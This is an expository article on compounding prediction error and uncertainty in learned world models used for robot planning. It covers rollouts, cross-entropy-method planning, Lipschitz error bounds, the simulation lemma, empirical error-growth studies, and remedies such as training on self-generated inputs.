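# Compounding error and uncertainty in learned world models used for planning

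## Learned world models, planning and two kinds of uncertainty

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment, and often a reward, from the current state and an action. An agent can use these predictions to try out actions before carrying them out. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold mental "working models" of the physical world. Today's world models are mostly neural networks, and engineers use them to control robots and train game-playing agents. Their predictions are never exactly right, and an agent that plans many steps ahead bases each new prediction on the previous one.

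### States, actions and what the camera shows

Suppose a robot arm has to push a T-shaped block across a table into a marked position while a fixed camera films the scene. A simulated version of this task, Push-T, is a standard test for world models. Time runs in discrete steps. The state $s_t$ is everything about the scene at step $t$ that affects what happens next, including the block's position, angle and speed, the position of the arm's fingertip, and the friction between block and table. The action $a_t$ is a small movement of the fingertip. After each action, the environment moves to a new state drawn from a transition distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step. The reward might be 1 when the block is in the marked position and 0 otherwise.

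A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. A good policy makes the return large, which is the sum of rewards over a run. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$J_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

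The robot receives only an observation $o_t$, the camera image, and not the state itself. A single image shows the block's position but not its speed, no image shows the friction, and the arm may hide a corner of the block. Because of this partial observability, a policy has to use the whole history of images and actions. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) sets up the problem this way for PlaNet, an agent that plans from camera images alone. The agent can use the history to form a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the scene. For instance, two consecutive images are enough to narrow down the block's speed.

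### From one prediction to a rollout

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the bare form of the model as

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and the hats mark predictions. Training is ordinary supervised learning. The robot records many transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, and an optimiser adjusts $\theta$ until the predictions match the records as closely as it can manage. Many models output a probability distribution over next states where this one outputs a single guess.

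One step is seldom enough to plan with, because a push that brings the block nearer to its goal now may leave the fingertip on the wrong side of it later. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back in as the next input:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(s_t, a_t), \quad \hat{s}_{t+2} = f_\theta(\hat{s}_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), \quad \ldots$$

The resulting sequence is a rollout, and the number of steps, $H$, is its horizon. After the first step, which starts from a real state, the model takes its own output as input.

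In an open-loop rollout, the agent fixes the actions in advance, say five short pushes to the right, and the model applies them regardless of what it predicts along the way. In a closed-loop rollout, a policy chooses each action based on the latest predicted state, so if the predicted block starts to turn, the policy can push on the other side. An error in a predicted state changes later states in both cases, but in a closed-loop rollout it also changes later actions. Control engineers also use "closed-loop" for a controller that reacts to real sensor readings, whereas the policy in a rollout reacts only to predictions.

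### Two ways to use the model

In decision-time planning, an agent searches the model for a good course of action when it has to act, usually with open-loop rollouts. In background planning, the model generates closed-loop rollouts and a learning algorithm uses them to improve a policy. When the robot has to act, it just follows that policy. PlaNet plans at decision time and has no policy network, while Dreamer, a later family of agents, uses background planning.

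Background and decision-time planning differ largely in when the computation happens. Background planning does it during training, so the finished policy can act at once. Decision-time planning repeats its search at every step, but if someone moves the marked position on the table, the robot can plan towards the new one without retraining. Model errors also affect the two differently. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that a decision-time planner encounters the model's errors again at every step. A policy trained on wrong predictions keeps the resulting behaviour until it is retrained. Some systems combine the two approaches. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, uses a learned policy to propose moves and a search to refine them.

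### The cross-entropy method

Decision-time planning must find good action sequences among an enormous number of possible ones. The most common method in this literature is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which keeps a probability distribution over action sequences and repeatedly shifts it towards the sequences that score well. PlaNet's version works as follows.

1. For each of the next 12 steps, start with a normal distribution over actions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
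2. Draw 1,000 action sequences from these distributions.
3. Roll each sequence out in the model from the current state estimate and add up the predicted rewards.
4. Rank the sequences and keep the best 100, often called the elites.
5. Refit the distributions: the new mean at each step is the average of the elites' actions at that step, and the new spread is how far the elites lie from that average.
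6. Go back to step 2. After ten passes, return the mean action for the current step.

In the block-pushing task, the first 1,000 sequences are mostly aimless movement, but a few happen to nudge the block in the right direction. The second batch clusters around those few, and by the tenth the samples are variations on one push. Choosing a single action this way takes 10,000 rollouts, or about 120,000 one-step predictions. The method needs only a score for each sequence, not the model's gradients.

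Hafner and colleagues found that CEM did better than taking the best of 1,000 random sequences on all six of their simulated control tasks. CEM used ten times as many rollouts, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refitting. They also ran the planner on one task, a running robot, with the true simulator in place of the learned model. The best horizon was near 8 steps. A horizon of 6 was too short, and much longer horizons made the results worse because the space of possible sequences grew too large to search. A long horizon can therefore hurt even when every prediction is correct.

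A failed plan, then, is weak evidence of a bad model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three published world models on Push-T and two navigation tasks. The models read actions in blocks of five, and the standard CEM planner drew each of the five independently. Independent draws largely cancel out, so the average action over a block had a standard deviation of only 0.45, against 0.89 in the data used to train two of the models. When the planner instead drew one action per block and held it for all five steps, failures fell from 135 to 61 over 1,188 episodes, with the same models and the same number of rollouts. At least 55% of the original failures (38% at the lower end of the confidence range) therefore came from the search.

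### Replanning

The robot can execute only the first action of its plan, look at the new camera image, and plan again from where the block really is. This is replanning, and control engineers call the full loop model-predictive control. It replaces predicted states with real observations before the robot has acted on many predictions. PlaNet replans at every step. So does the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a Meta project in which the robot plans towards a picture of the desired outcome.

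Other systems replan less often to save computation. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, the controller carried out a whole plan before making a new observation, and it could plan at most three times. On the two navigation tasks, the standard planner had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan and in 33 after its third. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, where one model's failures fell from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. A plausible reason is that a new observation corrects only the starting point. The new plan comes from the same model and the same search, so any error that either makes whenever the fingertip touches the block will recur.

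### Measured states and latent states

Some world models predict physical quantities that sensors can measure, such as joint angles or the block's position and orientation. A well-known example is PETS, which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Errors in such a model have physical units, so a person can see that it puts the block two centimetres too far left and judge whether that matters. However, these models need measurements of the quantities they predict, and measuring the position of a loose block on a table requires markers or a separate tracking system.

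Alternatively, the state can be learned from images. An encoder network compresses what the camera has shown into a vector, the latent state, and the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Each of PlaNet's images contains 12,288 numbers, while its latent state has 230, split between a memory and a random part. This design is called a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). PlaNet learns the latent state partly by reconstructing images from it, but it doesn't generate images when it plans, which makes it fast enough to evaluate 10,000 rollouts per action.

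Newer robot models often take an encoder that has already learned from large amounts of video, freeze it, and train only the predictor. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters this way, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Their planner has no reward function. It encodes a picture of the goal as a vector $z_g$ and uses CEM to find the actions whose rollout ends closest to it:

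$$\arg\min_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \lVert \hat{z}_{t+H} - z_g \rVert_1 .$$

In the block-pushing task, $z_g$ would come from a photograph of the block in its marked position. Distances between latent vectors have no physical units, and a small distance does not guarantee that the predicted block is close to the real one. The measure is still useful, as Zholus and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's latent rollout error and its success at planning.

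### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

RoboJEPA outputs one prediction for each state and action, with no indication of how reliable it is. A prediction can be unreliable for two different reasons.

When the robot pushes on the very end of the T's stem, the block may swing left or right, depending on specks of dust and differences of a fraction of a millimetre in the point of contact, which are too small for the camera to resolve. This uncertainty is called aleatoric. It comes from randomness or hidden information in the environment, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Recording a thousand more pushes would give a more precise estimate of the probability of a left swing, but the model still could not predict which way the block will swing on the next push.

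Now suppose the table has a raised rim, and every push in the training data took place in the middle of the table. The block may behave consistently when it hits the rim, but the model has no data on those collisions and has to extrapolate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. A few dozen pushes against the rim might remove most of it.

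*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin whose probability of heads an observer has to learn from flips. Suppose, to make up some numbers for it, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 flips the estimate of that 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 flips about half a point. The next flip is as unpredictable as the first. For a world model the same split takes the form

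$$\mathrm{Var}(s_{t+1}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(s_{t+1} \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[s_{t+1} \mid \theta]\big),$$

for a given state and action, where $\theta$ now ranges over all the models that fit the data reasonably well. The first term is the randomness that each of those models predicts, averaged over them, and corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The second is how far their average predictions differ, and corresponds to epistemic uncertainty. As data accumulate, the models that still fit come to agree and the second term shrinks towards zero. In practice researchers often estimate it with an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models.

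The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe. A sharper camera might show which way the stem is about to slip, and the agent could then learn to predict part of what had looked random. Even a deterministic simulator can look random to the agent. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this happened in their tasks because the images hid part of the starting state.

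A planner that doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty can choose badly. Suppose the model gives a push on the stem a 60% chance of success, based on hundreds of similar recorded pushes, and a push along the rim 90%, based on none. A planner that compares only these numbers picks the rim. The 60% is close to a real frequency, so the planner can sensibly weigh it against other options, or avoid that push if a miss would have serious consequences. The 90% reflects only how the model extrapolates, and drawing more samples from the same model will not correct it because every sample shares the same error.

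While the robot is still collecting data, the rim is worth trying because the outcome would improve the model, whereas another push on the stem would add almost nothing. Chua and colleagues warn that an agent unable to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart may keep choosing actions with high predicted variance in the hope of learning from them, when the variance is only noise. Once data collection has ended, the model's lack of knowledge about the rim is a reason to keep the block away from it.

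## How small prediction errors grow over a rollout

Suppose a model of the block-pushing task misplaces the block by at most a tenth of a millimetre in a single step, which is too little to notice in one prediction. A 50-step rollout applies the model 50 times, and from the second step onwards each prediction starts from a block that is already slightly out of place. After 50 steps, the error could be about a millimetre or more than ten centimetres, depending mostly on how each push changes the existing displacement.

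### The error recursion

Let $f$ be the true dynamics, without randomness for now, and $f_\theta$ the model. The real block and the predicted block start in the same state and receive the same actions, as in an open-loop rollout. The compounding error after $k$ steps is the distance $e_k = \lVert \hat{s}_k - s_k \rVert$, and one step later it is

$$e_{k+1} = \lVert f_\theta(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k) \rVert .$$

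The two terms differ because the model is not the environment and also because the predicted block is not where the real one is. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat{s}_k, a_k)$, the true result of pushing the misplaced block, separates these effects:

$$e_{k+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert f_\theta(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - f(\hat{s}_k, a_k) \rVert}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat{s}_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k) \rVert}_{\text{old error, carried forward}} .$$

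This is the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Even if the model predicted this step perfectly, the old error would remain because the prediction would start from the wrong state. Since $e_k$ itself consists of a new error and a carried one, each prediction carries the errors from all earlier steps.

### How far one step can stretch a distance

Turning the recursion into a bound requires a limit on how much the carried error can grow in one step. The Lipschitz constant $K$ of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If two copies of the block start 1 mm apart and receive the same push, a constant of 1.1 means they end up at most 1.1 mm apart, and the same proportion holds for every other starting distance. Pushing the block into a corner of the table's rim brings the copies together, while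 pushing on the end of the stem can send one left and the other right.

Environments with randomness also need a distance between probability distributions. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. Suppose a nudge moves the block 5 cm left or right with equal probability, and the model predicts 5.1 cm left or right with equal probability. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.1 cm. Total variation distance, which compares only how much probability the distributions place on the same outcomes, is 1, its maximum, because no outcome is possible under both. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

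They also extended the constant $K$ to random environments by treating each step as a random draw of one deterministic function, which is applied to the state. $K$ is the largest constant among those functions. In their grid-world example, where a robot sometimes slips sideways, $K$ is 2 because an obstacle can stop one of two neighbouring robots while the other moves on, which doubles the distance between them.

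### The bound

Assume that the one-step error never exceeds $\varepsilon$. The recursion becomes $e_{k+1} \le \varepsilon + K e_k$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, it gives $e_1 \le \varepsilon$, then $e_2 \le \varepsilon + K\varepsilon$, then $e_3 \le \varepsilon + K\varepsilon + K^2\varepsilon$, and after $n$ steps

$$e_n \le \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} K^i .$$

The term $\varepsilon K^i$ is an error the model made $i$ steps before the end, multiplied by up to $K$ at each later step.

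Asadi and colleagues proved this for stochastic environments, with $e_n$ as a Wasserstein distance and $K$ as the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. The derivation above used the environment's constant. Adding and subtracting $f_\theta(s_k, a_k)$ instead gives the same recursion with the model's constant. Both inequalities hold, so $K$ can be the smaller of the two.

The route that uses the model's constant requires a small one-step error only at the real states along the true trajectory, which is close to what a test on held-out recordings measures. With the environment's constant, the error must instead be small at the states the model predicts, where nobody has recorded what really happens. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the environment's constant, so it assumes a small one-step error at every state the rollouts visit.

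Engineers can control the model's Lipschitz constant by limiting the size of the network's weights. Asadi and colleagues did this in models of two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They trained a policy inside each model and tested it in the actual task. An intermediate limit gave the best results. A loose limit can let the model amplify its errors, while a very tight one raises its one-step error because the model cannot reproduce dynamics that push states apart.

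### A one-step error of 0.01 over 50 steps

In centimetres, the tenth of a millimetre from the opening example is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The bound then allows these errors, also in centimetres:

| Steps | $K = 0.9$ | $K = 1$ | $K = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

At $K = 0.9$ each old error shrinks at every step, so the total never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-K) = 0.1$, however long the rollout. At $K = 1$ the errors add up, and at $K = 1.1$ they grow exponentially. The largest error in the table is three times the smallest at 12 steps, the horizon PlaNet uses, and more than a hundred times the smallest at 50 steps.

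Reducing the one-step error through better training extends the usable rollout much less when $K$ is above 1. The error bound stays at or below 1 cm for 100 steps at $K = 1$ and for 25 steps at $K = 1.1$. Halving the one-step error extends these limits to 200 and 31 steps.

This bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because some systems reach it exactly. Asadi and colleagues describe an environment that multiplies a one-dimensional state by $K$ and a model that does the same but always adds $\varepsilon$. The errors all have the same sign, so after $n$ steps the gap between the predicted and true states equals the bound.

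For a moving object observed at short intervals, $K$ is slightly above 1. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for a state made up of position and velocity. A small error in velocity shifts the predicted position a little more at each step, and $K$ exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to the interval. Shorter intervals bring $K$ closer to 1, but the rollout then needs more steps to cover the same time. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes values of $K$ above 1 as the norm for chaotic systems and contact-heavy manipulation.

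Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, estimated how much small latent world models stretch the distance between states. They rolled pairs of latent states forward 20 steps under the same actions and divided each pair's final distance by its initial distance. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 2.5 for a pendulum model and 3.0 for a pole-balancing model, or roughly 5% growth per step. The pendulum model's 20-step prediction error was still only about $10^{-4}$, so a model can stretch distances and predict well if its one-step errors are small enough. An extra training loss on multi-step predictions lowered the pendulum model's ratio to 1.7. An upright pendulum is unstable, so a model that shrank every displacement would predict its motion incorrectly.

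All of this assumes fixed actions. In a closed-loop rollout the policy reacts to the misplaced state, so the action is off as well. If $K_s$ is the constant of the dynamics with respect to the state, $K_a$ the constant with respect to the action, and $K_\pi$ that of a deterministic policy, the factor per step becomes

$$K_s + K_a K_\pi ,$$

a simplified form of the constant in Fan and Ramadge's analysis. With $K_s = 1$, $K_a = 0.1$ and $K_\pi = 1$, the policy alone moves the example from the column for $K = 1$ to the column for $K = 1.1$. This is again the worst case. A policy that steers the block back on course can make the displacement smaller.

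### From wrong states to wrong values

A planner ranks plans by predicted reward, so a misplaced block matters only insofar as it changes the return. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, a state error of $e_n$ causes a reward error of at most $K_R e_n$, which the discount multiplies by $\gamma^n$. Adding up all steps gives the value bound of Asadi and colleagues, which they prove for the simple case of a single available action:

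$$|V(s) - \hat{V}(s)| \le \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n K_R\, \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} K^i = \frac{\gamma K_R\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)} .$$

The bound holds for $K$ below $1/\gamma$. Above that, the sum grows without limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1.1$, for example, the state error can grow by 10% a step while the discount reduces its weight by only 1%.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that still count under the discount. It is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. At $K = 1$ the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, because the state error grows linearly with the number of steps and the value sums that error over the whole horizon. At a fixed $K$ below 1, the state error levels off and the bound grows only linearly with the effective horizon.

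The square also appears in an older result, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002 for environments with a finite list of states. It does not use distances between states. It assumes that in every state and for every action the model puts at most a share $q$ of the probability on the wrong next states, and that its reward predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon_R$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the misplaced probability costs at most $\gamma q/(1-\gamma)$ at the first step. Whatever error the value of the next state has then carries over, discounted by $\gamma$. If $D$ is the largest value error in any state,

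$$D \le \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \quad \text{so} \quad D \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma q}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

One factor of the effective horizon reflects how much error a single wrong transition can cause, and the other is the number of steps at which one can occur. Reward errors lack the first factor, so Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022) consider them less serious in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

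For long horizons the lemma is far too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the recursion, in which the model can misplace a fresh share $q$ at every step, even of probability that has already gone astray. The total soon exceeds 100%. They track the share still on the right path, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-q)^t$, and obtain

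$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-q)} .$$

For a model with exact rewards and $q = 0.01$, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Effective horizon (also the largest possible value) | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the simulation lemma's bound on the value error is ten times the largest possible value. Lobel and Parr show that the new bound is tight by constructing an example that reaches it. The agent never leaves a rewarding state in the real environment, but in the model it drops out of that state with probability $q$ at each step. The two bounds agree for small $q$, so the value error can grow with the square of the horizon as long as model errors are small.

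The value bound fails in the block-pushing task because the reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the marked position, which makes $K_R$ infinite there. The lemma can handle the jump, but it treats a block that is a tenth of a millimetre off as being in an entirely different state. It therefore fails for a deterministic model that is never exactly right, because $q$ is then 1.

Luo and colleagues also object that the lemma needs the largest error over all states and actions, which nobody can check in practice. Versions that use the average error on the training data keep the squared effective horizon and add a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. Training a model to match the distribution of whole trajectories, instead of single steps, makes the model-error term linear in the effective horizon, though Luo and colleagues note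 that this takes more data for the same level of error.

These results also imply that the policy that is best in the model can fall short of the truly best one by at most twice the bound on value error. The factor of two arises because the model may undervalue the truly best policy and overvalue its own best policy, each by up to that bound. The guarantee holds only if the bound covers both policies.

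### When the worst case overstates the error

The bound on state error describes the worst case, in which all the errors add in the same direction. If the one-step errors in the example with $K = 1$ are instead independent with mean zero, the typical error after 50 steps is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 0.07$ cm rather than 0.5 cm.

Another exaggeration comes from raising $K$ to a power, as if every step could stretch an error by the maximum. Take a system with two state variables in which each step halves both and then adds the old value of the second to the first. In matrix form,

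$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

One step can lengthen a displacement by up to 21%, so $K = 1.21$, and over 50 steps the bound is about 59,000 times the one-step error. But ten steps shrink any displacement to 2% of its size or less, and the actual error can never exceed about five times the one-step error. Displacements shrink in the long run because the matrix's eigenvalue, the factor by which a displacement along certain directions changes per step, is 0.5. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore sums the sizes of the powers $A^i$, which is never larger than the sum of $K^i$ and is often much smaller.

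Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, found that errors in trained models can grow far less than the worst case allows. Their models predict the state of a network of 50 connected nodes. From the connections and the model's weights, they computed a worst-case growth factor per step, which ranged from 8.7 for a simple chain to 224.9 when every node connected to every other. Even a factor of 8.7 would multiply an error by about $10^{30}$ over 32 steps, but the measured errors barely changed between steps 4 and 32, and the fully connected network had the smallest. Some rollouts diverged in networks with factors between 16 and 24, so the factor was also a poor predictor of which models would fail.

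Contact causes the opposite problem, an unbounded Lipschitz constant. If the fingertip just touches the block in one copy of the scene and just misses it in the other, an arbitrarily small difference in position decides whether the block moves. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) points out that a Lipschitz bound becomes vacuous at such places. The bound then allows any error, even in a rollout where the fingertip never comes near the edge of the block.

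### Errors measured in real and simulated systems

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, set out to find what drives error growth by varying one property at a time. Their main test system is linear,

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t ,$$

with three state variables, one random action per step and a little random noise $\omega_t$. They set all the eigenvalues of $A$ to a chosen number $\rho$ and drew its other entries, and those of $B$, at random. Neural networks learned one-step predictions from 100 trajectories, and the researchers compared their rollouts with 100 new ones.

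The eigenvalue $\rho$ mattered most. When $\rho$ was well below 1, the error fell over the first few steps and then stayed level, and below 0.25 the exact value made little difference. As $\rho$ approached 1, the predictions got rapidly worse, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot. These results match the recursion, since in a linear system an old error shrinks or grows at the same rate as any other displacement. They also confirm that bounds based on powers of $K$ can be loose, because the errors levelled off when $\rho$ was well below 1 even though the matrices could still stretch some displacements in a single step.

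Adding random noise raised the level of the error without making rollouts diverge faster, as expected, since noise enters the recursion through $\varepsilon$ and not $K$. When Lambert and colleagues enlarged the state from 3 variables to 81 and changed nothing else, errors compounded much faster, because each variable was now a sum over many others and the matrix stretched distances more. When they capped the size of the matrix's rows, the larger state raised the starting error but not its rate of growth.

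Network design made little difference. Networks with one hidden layer of 32 units did nearly as well as networks with three layers of 512, and using more than about ten training trajectories hardly helped. This was partly because each trajectory of these linear systems had its own $A$ and $B$, which the network was not given, so much of the error would have remained under any design. Removing the effect of the actions cut the error about a hundredfold. Even a model that always predicted zero performed comparably.

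The simulated robots (a pole on a cart, a quadrotor drone and a robot arm with five joints) are better evidence on this point. Errors differed greatly between robots, and no type of model was best on all three. On the arm, replacing each angle with its sine and cosine clearly improved predictions, especially over the first 50 steps, even though the state grew from 10 numbers to 15. This change removes the jump in an angle's value from 360 degrees back to 0.

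Lambert and colleagues conclude that the system's dynamics often affect error growth much more than the choice of model does. They tested fairly small networks that predict the measured state one step ahead, and newer designs have made a bigger difference. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, control compounding error with layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and a rule for cutting off uncertain rollouts. They routinely plan 64 to 512 steps ahead. In the quadrotor tests of *SkyJEPA* (2026), each step around step 30 added about 0.14 to the error of a model that predicts the measured state and about 0.06 to that of a latent model. A better design can thus slow error growth considerably, but it doesn't change the drone's own instability.

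Rollout error can level off even when the predictions are useless. In a system with $\rho$ well below 1, it levels off because old errors fade. But it also stops growing once the prediction is unrelated to the true state, because the distance between two unrelated states of the same system is limited. Lambert and colleagues show this with the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 that are a standard example of chaos. Its trajectories circle around two points, and tiny differences at the start soon determine which of the two a trajectory is circling. The rollout error stayed bounded, at a size comparable to the distance between the two points. Errors on the simulated robots also often levelled off, in most cases only after the predictions had become useless for control.

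The real-world data came from two robots. One was a 27-gram quadrotor, whose tilt and heading the model had to predict from its motor voltages. The flights lasted 1 to 5 seconds, and most ended in a crash or a loss of control. Models trained on data recorded at a lower frequency predicted better, whereas Fan and Ramadge recommend short intervals based on their analysis. The difference is probably due to sensor noise, which their analysis leaves out. Over a very short interval the drone barely moves, so the noise obscures the change the model has to learn. The other robot was a walking quadruped with 52 state variables and 60 action variables, but only 3,800 recorded data points. The high dimension hurt models that predicted the whole next state rather than just the change from the current one.

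In these tests, the model received the actions that the robot had carried out. When Lambert and colleagues repeated the simulated-robot tests with the controller choosing each action from the predicted state, as in a closed-loop rollout, the error rose about tenfold on all three robots.

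## Why planning leads a model into states it predicts badly

A world model learns from recorded states, but planning gives it different inputs for two reasons. A rollout feeds the model its own predictions, which may be states that the environment never produces. The planner also searches for actions with high predicted returns, and some of those predictions are high only because the model is wrong. Researchers call inputs that resemble the training data in-distribution and all others out-of-distribution.

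### When predictions become inputs

The weight of a pendulum on a string of length 1 always lies on a circle of radius 1. A model that predicts the weight's two coordinates will sooner or later put it slightly off the circle, and no recording shows what happens from there. Venkatraman (2017) gives this example in a thesis and notes that more data cannot cover these positions, because the real pendulum can never be in them.

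*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) shows how a small defect in a model can lead to large errors in a rollout. In a simple video game, a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth across it. The model predicts every pixel of the next image from the current image, which doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving. It can predict everything else in the game perfectly. But once it puts a bullseye in the wrong place, its next input is an image that never occurs in the game. It then gets more pixels wrong, and within a few steps the targets tend to disappear from the rollout, so the planner finds little reward in shooting.

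That model had the lowest one-step error possible for its type. Another model of the same type makes the same mistakes on real images but predicts sensibly from its own flawed images, and a planner can use it. Both have the same one-step error, so standard training does not favour the second.

### Training on self-generated inputs

One remedy is to train the model on the inputs that it will meet in a rollout. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, introduced a method called Data as Demonstrator, which needs no new recordings:

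1. Train the model on the recorded transitions.
2. Roll it out from the start of each recording.
3. Pair each predicted state with the real next state in the recording, and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Retrain on all the data and return to step 2. After the last pass, keep the model with the lowest error on held-out recordings.

Suppose the block was recorded at 10.0 cm before a push and 11.0 cm after it, but the rollout has drifted and puts the block at 10.2 cm before the push. The new pair has 10.2 cm as its input and 11.0 cm as its target, so the retrained model learns to correct the drift. The original method covered systems without actions. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) extended it to controlled systems and tested it on physical robots.

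In the thesis experiments, with one type of learner, the method reduced multi-step error by 45% for a pendulum, 57% for a pole on a cart and 43% for a simulated helicopter. With a random forest, it reduced the helicopter error by only 0.3%. The largest improvement on a real system was for a slot car on a track, which Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues modelled with linear equations in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*. Standard training gave a matrix with a largest eigenvalue of 1.0122, which multiplies an error by about 38 over 300 steps. The method lowered the eigenvalue to 0.9986, and the 300-step error fell from 0.54 to 0.03, on a scale where the track has length 1.

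In theory, the error grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially. This result assumes fresh recordings at every pass, but the experiments reused one batch. It also guarantees only that one of the models produced along the way is good, and the multi-step error can rise from one pass to the next. Each pass adds a new set of rollouts to the data and requires retraining on all of it.

The corrections are also artificial, because a real block at 10.2 cm would end up at about 11.2 cm after the push, not at 11.0 cm. If the data also contain a real push from 10.2 cm, the learner has to fit two different targets to the same input. Venkatraman acknowledges that such conflicts can keep the method from finding a good model. Pulling every rollout back towards a recording also suits a slot car better than an unstable system such as an upright pendulum.

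In random environments, the method can make even a perfect model worse. Talvitie's example is a coin that is flipped once and then stays as it landed. The model's rollout disagrees with the environment half the time, and each disagreement counts as an error even though the model's probabilities are exactly right. In the block-pushing task, the stem might swing left in the rollout but right in the recording. The training pair would then teach the model that a block lying on the left jumps to the right one step later. Talvitie's guarantees therefore cover only deterministic environments. They also require that the rollout's actions not depend on the state. Under those conditions, the error on self-generated inputs gives a tighter bound on the value error than the one-step error does.

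In the game with moving bullseyes, training the model on its own outputs led to a good policy, while training on real states failed. When the bullseyes stood still, so that a perfect model was possible, training on real states worked better. Training on the model's own outputs also created a feedback loop. If a target has vanished from the model's image but is present in the next image of the training pair, the model learns that targets can appear out of nowhere. This makes its next rollouts worse and the next corrections larger. Performance collapsed when a single model learned from rollouts of the full 15 steps. Talvitie's safe version trains a separate model for each step of the rollout. Short training rollouts avoided the collapse with less computation, but the theory does not determine how short they should be.

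### Predicting the outcome of a whole sequence

Another remedy is never to feed a prediction back in. The multi-step model of Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, consists of $H$ separate functions. The function for $h$ steps takes the real starting state and the first $h$ actions, and outputs the state they lead to:

$$\hat{s}_{h+1} = \hat{T}_h(s_1, a_1, \ldots, a_h) .$$

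In a closed-loop rollout, the policy uses the predicted $\hat{s}_2$ to choose $a_2$, but the model computes $\hat{s}_3$ from $s_1$, $a_1$ and $a_2$. An error in $\hat{s}_2$ can make the policy choose a poor action, but the model never takes $\hat{s}_2$ as input.

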